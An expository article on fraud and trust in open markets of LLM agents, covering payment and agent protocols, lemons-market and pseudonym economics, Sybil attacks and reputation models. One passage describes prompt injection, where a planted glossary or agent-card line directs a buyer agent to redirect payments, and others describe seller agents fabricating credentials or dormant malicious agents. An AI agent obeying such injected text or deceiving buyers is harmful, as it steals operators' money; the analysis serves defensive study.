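# Fraud, deception and trust in open markets of LLM agents

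## How open markets of LLM agents work

In a market of LLM agents, programs look for services, agree on prices and pay one another, usually without a person approving each deal. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, decides on actions and carries them out through tools, messages or payments. Each agent acts for its operator, the person or organisation that runs it. The buyer agent requests and pays for a service, and the seller agent provides it. Some of these markets are open, which means anyone may bring in an agent without approval from a central body. A buyer in an open market can choose from many sellers, but it has little information about most of them beyond what the sellers and other strangers report.

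### Agents and openness

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent as a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and plans again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back. The loop lets a program take a purchase from search to payment, and change its plan when a seller asks too high a price or fails to answer.

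The usual definition of an open system predates LLMs. In *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt define a system as open if agents can join and leave at any time and belong to different owners with different aims. They argue that, as a result, the agents are likely to be unreliable and self-interested, no agent can know everything about its surroundings, and no central authority can control them all. Owners of LLM agents also choose different models and write different instructions, and the other party to a deal normally sees neither.

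By contrast, an insurance company might run its own team of agents, in which one pulls the facts out of a claim, another assesses it and a third drafts the letter. The company picks the models, sets the permissions, logs the messages and can shut down any agent. The agents may well pass errors to one another, but none has a separate owner who profits when the assessor receives a false figure.

Reid and colleagues put such a team at one end of a scale and shared platforms, where a contract or the platform's terms bind every participant, in the middle. At the far end, an agent meets counterparties that nobody vouches for. Reid and colleagues consider it safest there to assume that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first. Some familiar deterrents are also missing, since an agent's identity can be short-lived and nobody can dismiss an agent the way a firm dismisses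 an employee.

### Trust and reputation

A buyer usually can't check everything before paying, so it has to trust the seller. The survey *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) defines trust as an agent's belief that the other party will keep its word, or return cooperation, "given an opportunity to defect to get higher payoffs". Under this definition, a buyer needs no trust in a seller that could gain nothing by cheating. Huynh and colleagues express the belief as the subjective probability that another agent will perform a particular action, formed before anyone can observe whether it does.

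Reputation is a public or shared signal about an agent, built from others' reports or past dealings. A survey by Ramchurn and colleagues distinguishes it from trust, which an agent develops through its own dealings with a partner. Reputation comes from the rest of the community and may then lead the agent to trust. In a large market, where a buyer may meet a given seller only once, buyers have to rely mostly on reputation. The survey describes simulations by Sen and Dutta in which liars who worked together did well when agents met only a few times and many of the others cooperated unconditionally. In every other scenario tested, agents that answered cooperation with cooperation did better.

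Openness also weakens reputation. A seller can deliver poor goods, leave once it is paid, and rejoin with a clean record, a tactic the survey described in 2004.

A buyer can also trust the rules of the market instead of the seller. Ramchurn and colleagues call this system-level trust, as opposed to individual-level trust. In their example, an auction where bidders call out their bids, nobody has to trust the auctioneer to report the bids honestly, because everyone has heard them. Such rules often reduce efficiency, so there is still a place for judging individual partners. When uncertainty is too great for that judgement to work, the market has to rely more on its rules.

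### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a company that makes water pumps needs a twenty-page manual translated from German into Vietnamese. Nobody at the company reads Vietnamese. The company gives its buyer agent forty dollars and tells it to find a seller whose work includes a check by a human technical translator.

The agent begins by searching a catalogue. In a file-sharing network, a search finds who holds a known object (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*). Here the agent has to judge from descriptions who could do an open-ended job. It cannot tell how many separate sellers are behind the listings, or how many still operate. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*) examined a catalogue of paid services run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and found that its 25,163 listings led to only 811 distinct payment addresses.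 Two template-driven sites had produced more than three quarters of the listings. When the researchers contacted one web address at each of the catalogue's 910 hosts, about half replied with a request for payment, the sign of a working paid service. This share is a snapshot from a single round of minimal probes.

Next the agent reads what the sellers say about themselves. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is an open standard for messages between agents from different vendors. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a seller using A2A publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what the agent can do and how to reach it. One card in our example offers German–Vietnamese technical translation with review by certified translators. Since March 2026 the standard has supported signed cards. A signature can show who issued the card and that nobody has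 altered it since, but it can't show that the certified translators exist.

So the agent looks at the seller's reputation. The seller averages 4.9 stars from 212 ratings, but the agent cannot verify that these came from 212 independent customers. Ramchurn and colleagues note that a simple sum of ratings, like the one eBay used, is also biased upward when dissatisfied buyers leave no rating. An old score may not describe the present seller either. Zhang and colleagues warn that an operator may replace an agent's code, and that an agent may behave well in one line of business and badly in another. Two hundred good ratings for translating restaurant menus are therefore weak evidence that the seller can translate pump manuals, and even weaker if it has since switched to a cheaper model.

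Three sellers then quote $31, $28 and $12. The low quote may come from an efficient seller or from one that intends to skip the human review, and the buyer cannot tell which because it cannot see the sellers' costs. It also cannot be sure that the three quotes come from three different operators. LLM agents negotiate in ordinary language, so a seller can add new promises during the negotiation, such as "our reviewer trained as a mechanical engineer", that are as hard to check as the claims on its card.

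The agent picks the $28 offer and pays. x402 is a protocol that lets an agent pay for a web request in digital currency as part of the request itself. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes the sequence. The seller's server answers a request with a price, and the buyer repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator then verifies the authorisation and records the transfer on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The buyer signs before seeing any of the work. No person has to intervene, because the operator loads the agent's wallet in advance.

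Other arrangements delay payment. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes a protocol from the company Virtuals that keeps the payment in escrow until an "evaluator agent" has judged whether the work meets the agreed terms. The buyer no longer has to pay for unchecked work, but must also trust the evaluator. A seller who can corrupt the evaluator doesn't need to fool the buyer.

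The seller's agent then does the job, possibly using external tools, data sources or services, such as a terminology database in this case. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting LLM agents to them. The buyer sees none of this. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A does not describe what the seller's agent calls inside its own process. AI may also have written the tools. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

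When the buyer agent receives the translated manual, it can count the pages, confirm that the text is Vietnamese and translate a few passages back into German. It cannot tell whether a human ever read the manual. Checking every sentence thoroughly would cost about as much as doing the translation again. Inspection is even harder to justify for smaller purchases, and hardly any is worth its cost when the price is under ten cents. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a finding by the analytics firm Chainalysis that more than 87% of x402 payments on Base, the blockchain it studied, were for less than that amount.

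Finally, the agent rates the seller, giving five stars in good faith because the text reads fluently and arrived on time. If page 14 gives the wrong torque for a bolt, the company will find out when a technician in Hanoi strips the thread, long after the rating has been added to the seller's other 212. Even an honest rating reflects only what the buyer could see, but the next buyer will also treat it as evidence about what the first could not see.

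### Error, low effort, deception, fraud and attack

The wrong torque on page 14 could have several causes. It may be an honest error, where the model misread a table, the reviewer missed the mistake, and the seller otherwise did what it had promised. Or it may come from low effort. Perhaps the seller normally runs a second pass over technical figures but skipped it this time to save money, and had never promised one. In that case the buyer got less than it hoped for, but the seller made no false statement.

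Deception means causing another agent to hold a false belief in order to gain from it. If the seller's card lists four hundred translated manuals and the seller has translated none, it has tried to deceive every agent that reads the card. It has succeeded with any agent that believes the claim, even one that then buys elsewhere. Fraud means obtaining payment or some other advantage through deception about what is delivered. The seller commits fraud when it charges the pump maker for a human review and sends the machine's first draft.

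An outside attack can happen even when the buyer and seller are both honest. The common method is prompt injection, in which someone plants text where an LLM will read it, worded so that the model treats it as a command. For example, a stranger could edit a public glossary of pump terms to tell any agent that reads it to send its payments to a different wallet. A buyer agent that consulted the glossary and followed the instruction would send its money to that wallet. Mao and colleagues trace this kind of path, from a manipulated model to an unauthorised transfer that the payment system processes as genuine. The categories can overlap, as when a seller hides the same line in its own card and so uses prompt injection to commit fraud.

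The word "deception" can imply more about a model's inner workings than anyone knows. This section follows Reid and colleagues, who use such terms for patterns of behaviour and their effects, without claiming human-like intent. In this sense, a buyer agent holds a false belief when it acts on a false statement as though it were true. The operator may have typed in the claim about four hundred manuals, or a model told only to win customers may have invented it. The buyer loses the same twenty-eight dollars either way, but the remedies differ because penalising the operator is more effective against a lie the operator typed than against a model's habit of inventing credentials.

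Error is also hard to tell apart from dishonesty. Ramchurn and colleagues distinguish being able to do what one says from being willing to do it, but a two-star rating does not show which of these the seller lacked. A market that punishes every bad outcome as fraud will drive out honest sellers with weak models, but fraudulent sellers can pass off their fraud as error if the market forgives every bad outcome.

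### How far such markets exist in 2026

The protocols for trade between agents are further along than the trade itself. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* announced in spring 2026 that companies were using the protocol in production. The foundation behind x402 opened in July with forty members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google. But a company can support a protocol and use it only with known partners, and the industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted around the middle of the year described mostly internal assistants and tightly restricted customer-service agents. Deployments in open environments existed at a small scale. Consumers have moved faster, using freely available agents such as OpenClaw that act on the open web without approval from any company's risk department.

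Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 payment transactions on three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026, worth about $52.7 million, or an average of 26 cents each. Much of this was not trade between agents. A scheduled script leaves the same record as an agent, and Ling and colleagues add that anyone can inflate the count almost for free, because facilitators pay the network fees. After removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, Hodge was left with $25.6 million, of which between 0.6% and 7.5%, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. The estimate may be too low, because it treats as a script any agent that always pays one seller the same price. Even at several times the upper figure, the market would be small, so records of real trade between agents provide little evidence about how often sellers cheat.

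## Economic theory: why free entry and cheap identities favour fraud

The claim that openness favours fraud rests largely on economic theory, because there is so little trade between agents to observe. Most of that theory is about people who sell used cars or trade on early internet sites. Buyers are at a disadvantage when only the seller knows the quality of the goods, and their position gets worse when sellers can abandon a name that has a bad reputation or trade under many names at once.

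### Hidden quality

A new car loses much of its price when it leaves the showroom. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, attributed this to owners knowing more than buyers. After some months, the owner can tell whether the car is a lemon, meaning a bad car, but a buyer can't, so good and bad used cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who tend to keep them, so most of the used cars on offer are lemons.

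The same thing can happen to translations. Suppose five sellers offer to translate a manual. The job costs them $0, $10, $20, $30 and $40, depending on how well they do it, and a buyer who could judge the results would value each translation at one and a half times its cost. The $0 seller returns gibberish. Sales by the other four would create a total gain of $50, but buyers can't tell the sellers apart, so they will pay no more than the average value of the translations on offer.

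| Sellers still in the market, by cost | Average worth to a buyer | Seller who leaves at that price |
|---|---|---|
| $0, $10, $20, $30, $40 | $30 | $40 |
| $0, $10, $20, $30 | $22.50 | $30 |
| $0, $10, $20 | $15 | $20 |
| $0, $10 | $7.50 | $10 |
| $0 | $0 | – |

Eventually only gibberish is for sale, and nobody buys it. In Akerlof's version, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times that. At a price p, only owners who value their car at less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, so buyers refuse at every price.

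Whether the market collapses completely depends on the numbers. If buyers valued the translations at twice their cost, the first average would be $40 and all five sellers would stay. A milder and more general effect is a smaller market with lower average quality. Akerlof shows that trade survives if sellers know no more about each car than buyers do. Similarly, an operator often can't predict how well its own LLM agent will do a job, and the buyer then faces an ordinary risk. But a seller always knows whether it paid for a human reviewer, so on that point it knows more than the buyer.

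Services are worse than used cars in one respect, because a seller can change their quality from one job to the next. A translation agent decides how much work to put into each job, so the $40 seller can deliver gibberish tomorrow. As long as buyers judge by the average, most of the reward for good work goes to sellers as a group rather than to the one who did it. Akerlof counts lost honest trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with what cheated buyers lose. In the translation market, the $50 is lost even though nobody is cheated at the end.

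Ordinary commerce has remedies for this. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, a licence certifies a minimum level of skill, and a brand name lets a disappointed customer punish the seller by not buying again. In an open market of agents, it may be unclear who would enforce guarantees or issue licences. A brand name doesn't need such an authority, but it works only while the seller keeps the same name.

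### Dropping a bad name

A simple example shows how much a seller's name can be worth. An honest seller earns 2 a round, while a seller who cheats earns 5 in that round, a gain of 3. Sellers discount future earnings by a factor of 0.9 per round, so 2 in the next round is worth 1.8 today, and 2 in the round after that is worth 1.62. If buyers notice the cheating at once and never deal with the seller again, the seller loses future earnings worth 1.8 + 1.62 + 1.458 + … = 18 today, which exceeds the gain of 3 and makes cheating unprofitable.

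If the seller can come back under a new name for 0.01, buyers can't distinguish it from a real newcomer, so it loses only 0.01 and can cheat again in the next round. Cheating in every round is worth about 50 in total, compared with 20 for honesty.

Buyers can respond by putting every newcomer on probation for two rounds, during which it works without profit. A cheat who returns as a newcomer then forgoes 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, more than the 3 it gained by cheating, so honesty is again more profitable. One round would not deter it, because it would lose only 1.8. Two rounds also deter a seller from cheating each time it comes off probation, because that plan is worth about 18.4, compared with 20 for staying honest. But honest newcomers must serve the two rounds too. Measured from its arrival, an honest seller loses 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 of its 20, and one that wanted to do only two jobs earns no profit.

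Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a market in which players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats a cooperating partner, the cheater gets 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Everyone can see the history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free. If names were fixed, players could punish any name that had cheated in the previous round, and everybody would cooperate. With free names, they have to rely on a convention of "paying your dues", in which established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who accept this in return for better treatment later. Friedman and Resnick proved that a large market can't do much better than this convention.

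Friedman and Resnick showed that once players can make mistakes or act maliciously, no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) brings significantly more cooperation than dues, even though mistreating newcomers who have done nothing wrong can seem wasteful. For example, everyone could trust everyone until the first time anybody cheats, and nobody would cooperate after that. In theory this keeps all players honest, but a single typing error or malicious player would end all cooperation, and in a large population somebody slips in almost every round. The loss under dues is a fraction α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would yield, where α is the share of players replaced each round. It is about 1% when turnover is 2% and about 11% when turnover is 20%. An open market of agents could well be full of newcomers, and its loss would then be larger than that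 of a settled market.

A market could collect dues as a cash entry fee, so that the money isn't wasted. This works if all players are about equally rich, but it can fail if they aren't. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. Cheating a partner gains one unit, so the fee must be around 100 to deter a rich player. A poor player who expects to stay for ten rounds gets only about 10 from the market and won't join. Players could instead post a bond that they forfeit for cheating, but some authority would have to decide who cheated.

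They propose a name that is free but cannot be replaced. An intermediary checks who a person is and signs one pseudonym for that person in each market, using a cryptographic method that hides from the intermediary which pseudonym it has signed. Honest newcomers then need no probation, because others can see that they have given up the option of starting over under a new name. The scheme requires someone to ensure that each person gets only one name per market. One person can run any number of agents, so in a market of LLM agents the intermediary would have to give the name to the operator rather than to each agent.

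### Many names at once

Vouching by existing members of a market would reduce the need to put newcomers on probation, but only if buyers knew that those members were separate parties. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is hard to establish, because a participant in a network sees only messages. Unless a trusted authority ties each identity to one party, the participant must either test identities itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for others.

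To check that sellers are separate parties, a buyer has to set them a task that one party couldn't do alone. It might ask a hundred sellers to each solve a different computational puzzle in the same minute. A party with fifty times the resources of the weakest honest seller can still pass as fifty sellers. If the buyer tests them at different times, one computer can solve the puzzles in turn and pass as any number of sellers.

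Vouching has similar weaknesses. If ten members can admit a newcomer by vouching for it, a cheat who controls ten members can admit any number of others. A cheat with a single modest computer can also succeed if the honest members don't coordinate their tests. It presents one false identity to ten of them, a second to the next ten, and so on. With 1,000 honest members, it ends up with 100 identities, each vouched for by ten honest members.

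Douceur concluded that without a central authority, attacks using false identities are always possible, except under conditions that no large system could meet. Some systems that seem to have no central authority rely on one indirectly. For example, a network that treats each internet address as a separate participant depends on the organisations that allocate addresses, and may become insecure when those organisations change their rules. The proof does not show how much a seller gains from false identities, which depends on how the market turns ratings into scores.

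Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function is safe from Sybil identities. They treat ratings as a network, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it rates, and a reputation function turns this network into scores. The function is symmetric if agents' names make no difference, so two agents that swap places in the network also swap scores. An average star rating is symmetric, and so is PageRank, the method behind Google's early ranking of web pages.

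A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of who rated whom, and a cheat can copy that pattern. It creates one false identity for every agent in the market and has them rate each other exactly as the real agents did. The false twin of the best seller then has the same score as the best seller. A cheat rarely needs that many identities. According to *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), no symmetric scoring function can protect its ranking in all cases, even if each cheat may add only one identity.

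Some asymmetric functions do resist false identities, because they measure trust from a particular starting point, such as the buyer's own past partners. One of them, max-flow, limits an identity's score to the amount of trust that can pass to it from the buyer through chains of ratings. Suppose a buyer trusts a single old partner, and that partner has given a cheat 2 units of trust. No more than 2 units can reach any of the cheat's false identities, however highly they rate each other, so none can score higher than the cheat did alone. But Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that the identities can still profit together. The buyer works out each score separately, so a hundred identities can each score 2 and, if that is enough to win a job, can win the cheat a hundred jobs.

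Scores of this kind are also little use to a new buyer, which has no past partners to start from. An honest seller scores zero if nobody in the buyer's circle has rated it. All buyers could start from a common list of trusted agents, but somebody would have to draw up the list. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that no reputation system can be widely applicable, independent of trusted parties and resistant to Sybil identities all at once. There are also positive results, such as Christiano's (2016) proposal, in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, of a system with a proven guarantee of correctness under very pessimistic assumptions about its users.

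### What LLM agents change

All of this was known before LLMs, which mainly change the costs involved, starting with the cost of a convincing fake. *Ev-Trust* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the "negligible cost of fabrication" gives LLM agents a lasting reason to cheat. In its model, a seller keeps its fee minus the cost of the work, which is lower for poor work than for good. A seller that commits fraud keeps its fee minus only a penalty. If the promised human review brings the seller's costs to $20 on the $28 translation of the pump manual, the seller keeps $8 by doing the job and about $27 by sending the machine's first draft. Fraud therefore pays unless the seller expects a penalty of more than about $19.

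These payoffs are assumptions. Cheap generation also lowers the cost of honest work, so a seller that promised only a machine translation saves almost nothing by faking one. Fraud is most tempting when a seller promises something its model can't produce, such as a human check or a physical measurement, or work that needs a better model that costs much more to run.

In 2001, creating a new name already took only a few keystrokes. Making it a convincing stranger was harder, because it needed its own writing style and answers to a buyer's questions. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a used-car market in which one LLM agent writes listings for many sellers in different styles, all for the same bad cars. When one name's reputation falls below 0.3, the agent replaces it with a new one, which starts at 0.8. Newcomers don't have to earn a good reputation, so the market's rules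 favour whitewashing (escaping a bad reputation by changing names) about as much as they could.

Fake reviews get cheaper for the same reason. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) observes that generative models have made plausible text nearly free, and argues that limits on what each identity may do help only if identities cost something. A market can restrict ratings to paying customers, but a seller can buy from itself and get the money back. The seller then loses only the transaction fee, which the facilitator usually covers with x402.

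Agents also trade faster and can handle more deals, so they can complete more of them before buyers notice cheating. The earlier calculation assumed that buyers notice immediately. If they need five rounds, a cheating seller earns 5 in each of them and is worth 20.5 at the start, compared with 20 for an honest seller. Cheating then pays even if the seller is permanently excluded afterwards. In the pump example, the fraud is discovered only when a bolt fails, and an agent could finish many translations before then. Speed alone gives cheats only a limited advantage, because if a round shrinks from a day to a minute, an honest seller can also fit more rounds into its future. Whether cheating pays depends on how long fraud stays hidden compared with how long the seller expects to be in business.

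The ability to run copies is a bigger problem for probation. Friedman and Resnick's players use one name at a time, so they earn nothing while on probation. A program can keep selling under its old name while a spare name completes probation. If its sales are limited by the number of customers rather than the number of its names, the spare costs only the computing for two free jobs, perhaps 0.2 in total, and cheating for an extra 3 is profitable again. To prevent this, a market would have to charge real money for every new name, and that charge, like an entry fee, would be too low to deter rich operators or too high for poor ones.

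### Differences between agents

Whether the variety of agents in an open market makes fraud easier is a separate question from whether identities are cheap.

Buyers and sellers may not agree on what good work is. Akerlof describes shoppers in Indian bazaars who had to pick stones out of their rice. Sellers had added some of the stones on purpose, matching the colour and shape of the grains. Customers of an American supermarket could skip that work because its canned goods were of even quality. Agents have a similar problem with a word like "accurate". One operator may mean that a translation reads well, and another that somebody has checked every figure. Their ratings go into the same average, and a seller can use the confusion to promise accuracy in one sense and deliver it in the other.

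When agents are unreliable, buyers can also mistake honest errors for fraud. In the two-round probation example, if one honest job in ten fails by accident and buyers treat every failure as cheating, then cheating raises a seller's chance of probation from 10% to 100%. Honest sellers lose income to probation too, so a clean record is worth less. The extra loss from cheating therefore falls from 3.42 to about 2.63, which is less than the gain of 3, so probation no longer deters cheating. A third round would restore the deterrent, but honest sellers would then have to serve three rounds after every accident.

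Vulnerable buyers can keep fraud profitable even when most buyers are careful. Suppose one buyer in a hundred falls for a false listing. A human fraudster who had to spend an hour on each buyer would give up. An agent that can approach a buyer for 0.01 spends 1 on average for each sale that brings in 5, and its net gain of 4 is still twice the honest profit. Buyers did differ in vulnerability in simulations by Karten and colleagues, where those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4 made more purchases from fraudulent sellers than those running Gemini 3 Flash.

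A good argument on the other side is that identical agents all fall for the same trick. Computer security has long borrowed from biology the idea that diversity protects against attack, as Prost mentions. If all buyers run the same model, a fraudster can privately test thousands of listings on it, then use the one that works against every buyer. If buyers run ten different models, a listing that fools some may well fail with others, and those buyers can warn the rest.

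Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of variety. Variety helps when buyers have different blind spots, but hurts when they have different ideas of what they are paying for or when some are much easier to fool. A market could publish a common specification for each kind of job and still let buyers check the work with many different models. That seems better than either letting every buyer set their own specification or requiring a single approved model. Theory can't settle how these effects balance in a market with no common specification.

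### What held eBay together

Strangers have traded on eBay since the 1990s under names that required only an email address. The site survived both hidden quality and easily created names, so the most pessimistic versions of the theory are wrong about at least some open markets. But eBay had several supports that a market of agents may lack.

Newcomers got worse terms than established traders. Friedman and Resnick report that a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods but ship to an established buyer at once, and that new sellers might have to accept lower prices. When people traded game cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send first. Auction sites also offered insurance and links to escrow services, though insurance can encourage carelessness and escrow adds to the cost of a sale.

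Feedback gave sellers some reason to behave well. One buyer told Friedman and Resnick that after a mix-up, the seller had sent a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. Two studies from 2000 that they cite found that negative comments lowered a seller's prices for at least some kinds of product, while positive comments had no clear effect. The seller who sent the cheque plainly valued its record, but such payments can also make a record look better than the seller's actual dealings. Feedback also does little to deter a seller that is about to leave for good.

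The payment and the parcel were probably just as important. A cheque can be traced to a bank account, and a parcel often to a postal address, and these lead to a person whom a court can reach. A seller who opened a new email account still had the same bank and address, so eBay names were easy to register but much harder to separate from a real person. An agent that delivers a file and takes payment into a new digital wallet may leave no such trail.

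The sums are also smaller. A buyer might pay for escrow on a $300 camera, and might even go to court over it. But x402 payments average 26 cents, so any procedure that needs a person to look at the evidence costs more than the purchase. Guarantees for such purchases would have to run automatically or cover many deals together.

Institutions that counter uncertainty about quality also make a market less open. Akerlof warned that they tend to concentrate power. In India, where outside investors had good reason to fear being cheated, firms with a reputation for honesty could charge a monopoly price for it. A platform that checked operators' identities, held payments in escrow and settled disputes would be in a similar position, and it could also decide which agents were allowed to sell.

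## Formal trust models: from EigenTrust to Ev-Trust

Trust models are meant to work without a platform of this kind. Each one is a formula that scores a seller based on the buyer's own dealings with it and other agents' reports. The early models were built for file-sharing networks and online shops, and researchers have since adapted them to LLM agents. They work fairly well against sellers that cheat at random, but much worse against sellers that plan their cheating.

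### Counting good and bad deals

The simplest method, beta reputation, turns a seller's record into a probability. It adds one imaginary good deal and one imaginary bad deal to the real ones, then takes the share of good deals. A translator with two good ratings and one bad one scores (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6, and a newcomer scores 0.5. The imaginary deals keep a single rating from pushing the score to 0 or 1. They matter less as ratings accumulate, so a seller with 200 good ratings out of 300 scores 0.67.

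Those two scores are close, although the second is based on a hundred times as much evidence. For important decisions, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a more cautious score, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. By that measure, two good deals out of three score only 0.21, and 200 out of 300 score 0.61. In the same design, scores drift halfway back to 0.5 every thirty days, so an agent can't rely on old successes indefinitely. This also helps cheats, because a seller whose score has fallen to 0.1 returns to 0.3 after a month of inactivity.

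A cheat can register again instead of waiting a month. Under beta reputation, a seller with one good deal and two bad ones scores 0.4 and a newcomer scores 0.5, so the seller raises its score by opening a new account.

False ratings are harder to handle. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) describes two remedies proposed by the designers of beta reputation. A buyer can give less weight to reports from agents it trusts little, or it can discard ratings that lie far from the rest. Discarding outliers works against a lone liar, but if one party controls most of the accounts that rate a seller, the honest ratings become the outliers and are discarded.

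### Passing trust along a network

EigenTrust weights each rating by the reputation of the agent that gave it. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were answering almost any search with fake files (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003).

Each agent scores a partner by subtracting their bad dealings from their good ones, counting any negative result as zero. It then divides each score by the total over all partners, so that the scores it gives add up to 1. Without this step, a cheat could give its friends a million points each. Suppose the pump maker's buyer agent gives 0.75 of its trust to one partner and 0.25 to another. The first partner gives 0.4 of its own trust to a certain translator, and the second gives the same translator 0.8. The buyer's trust in the translator is then 0.75 × 0.4 +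 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. The buyer can then ask its partners' partners, and so on. After enough repetitions, every buyer arrives at the same scores. Kamvar and colleagues needed fewer than ten repetitions for a network of 1,000 members.

An agent's score can also be pictured as the share of time a walker would spend with it if the walker always moved from its current agent to one which that agent trusts. A gang whose members trust only one another would trap the walker, so at every step EigenTrust sends it back, with a fixed probability, to a short list of agents that are trusted from the start. Kamvar and colleagues call this list "essential" and warn that no gang member may be on it. They report that, with the list, the method greatly reduced bad downloads in simulations even when up to 70% of the network's members belonged to one gang.

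Several randomly assigned members compute each score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so the system doesn't need a central server to compute them. Kamvar and colleagues suggest putting the network's designers and first users on the list of trusted agents, because they have little reason to damage what they built. In a market, the first sellers would also have good reason to want a place on the list, because it would bring them customers.

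EigenTrust gives an unknown seller and a seller with a terrible record the same score, zero, so a cheat gains nothing by changing names, but an honest newcomer also starts at zero. The method also assumes that agents that supply good files rate others honestly. That is plausible among people sharing music, who lose nothing when somebody else's file is good, but a translation agent can do excellent work and still gain by giving its rivals low ratings.

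Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt built FIRE for open systems, where any one kind of information about a seller may be missing. It combines the buyer's own dealings, reports from witnesses, rules about roles and relationships (for example, trusting agents of the same owner), and references that the seller supplies from past customers. The references help a seller that is new to a particular buyer, though the seller will leave out the bad ones. FIRE also gives recent ratings more weight. *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2010) gives the formula, in which a rating's weight falls exponentially with age at a speed set by a parameter the designer chooses. With the parameter at 8, a rating from eight deals ago counts 37% as much as a fresh one.

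### Sellers that plan their cheating

A seller that understands the trust formula can exploit it. Salehi-Abari and White analysed a "con-man" that builds trust to a chosen level, cheats once, repairs the damage with good deals and cheats again. They proved that it can do this indefinitely against beta reputation, FIRE's record of a buyer's own dealings, and two other well-known models.

Under beta reputation, a con-man needs T/(1 − T) good deals after each fraud to return to trust level T, which is four deals when T is 0.8. For example, a seller with seven good deals and one bad one scores 8/10. If it cheats, its score falls to 8/11, or 0.73, and four good deals bring it back to 12/15, or 0.8. Under FIRE, with the speed parameter set to 8, recovery takes six good deals. The con-man has to know that parameter to calculate the number, but doesn't need to know any parameter under beta reputation.

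The score of 0.8 correctly reflects that the con-man delivers four times out of five, but the seller chooses which customer to cheat. It can translate four menus at $2 each and then take $400 for a manual that it never delivers.

One response is to make bad deals count for more. *DynaTrust* (2026), a defence against LLM agents that behave well until something activates them, uses a version of beta reputation in which negative feedback weighs much more than positive. If a bad deal counted as five, the con-man would need twenty good deals to return to 0.8. But an honest seller that makes a mistake in one job out of ten would then settle at about 9/14, or 0.64, well below the 0.8 of a con-man that defrauds one customer in 21. *DynaTrust* lowers trust most steeply for confirmed malicious acts, which assumes that the system can distinguish malice from error. Salehi-Abari and White proposed a model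 in which every fraud makes later trust harder to earn, so each repair takes longer than the last, but this works only while the seller keeps the same name.

Kerr and Cohen tested what happens when sellers can change names. Their simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers, with the sellers split into three equal groups. One group was honest, one cheated at random half the time, and one followed a plan. Buyers learned they had been cheated only after 14 days. Otherwise the conditions favoured the trust models, because buyers never lied and shared all their ratings with each other.

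For two of the five models tested, the table gives the average profit of a seller in the second or third group as a percentage of an honest seller's. In Basic Trunits, the market operator holds some of a seller's "trust units" in escrow during each sale, and the seller loses them if it cheats.

| What the seller does | Beta reputation | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats at random, half the time | 63% | 0% |
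| Honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, takes a new name | 59% | 101% |
| Always cheats, and keeps taking new names | 229% | 292% |
| Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | 126% | 35% |
| Runs all three planned frauds at once under different names | 288% | 578% |
| Delivers honestly, but sells under many names | 307% | 521% |

Random cheating, the usual test in earlier research, wasn't profitable under either model. Constant cheating under a series of new names was very profitable, partly because these sellers advertised every product in the market, including ones they couldn't make. Their offers crowded out the honest ones, and buyers rarely found a good seller to return to. Basic Trunits defeated cheating on large sales, because a large sale puts more units at stake, but it gave each new name some starting units.

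The combined plan beat all five models without the seller knowing which one was in use. Plans that failed only left idle accounts behind. Beta reputation resisted the combined plan best, but cheating sellers still made nearly three times as much profit as honest ones. In the last row of the table, no seller cheated a buyer, but sellers with many names took trade from honest sellers with one because buyers choose at random among equally good offers.

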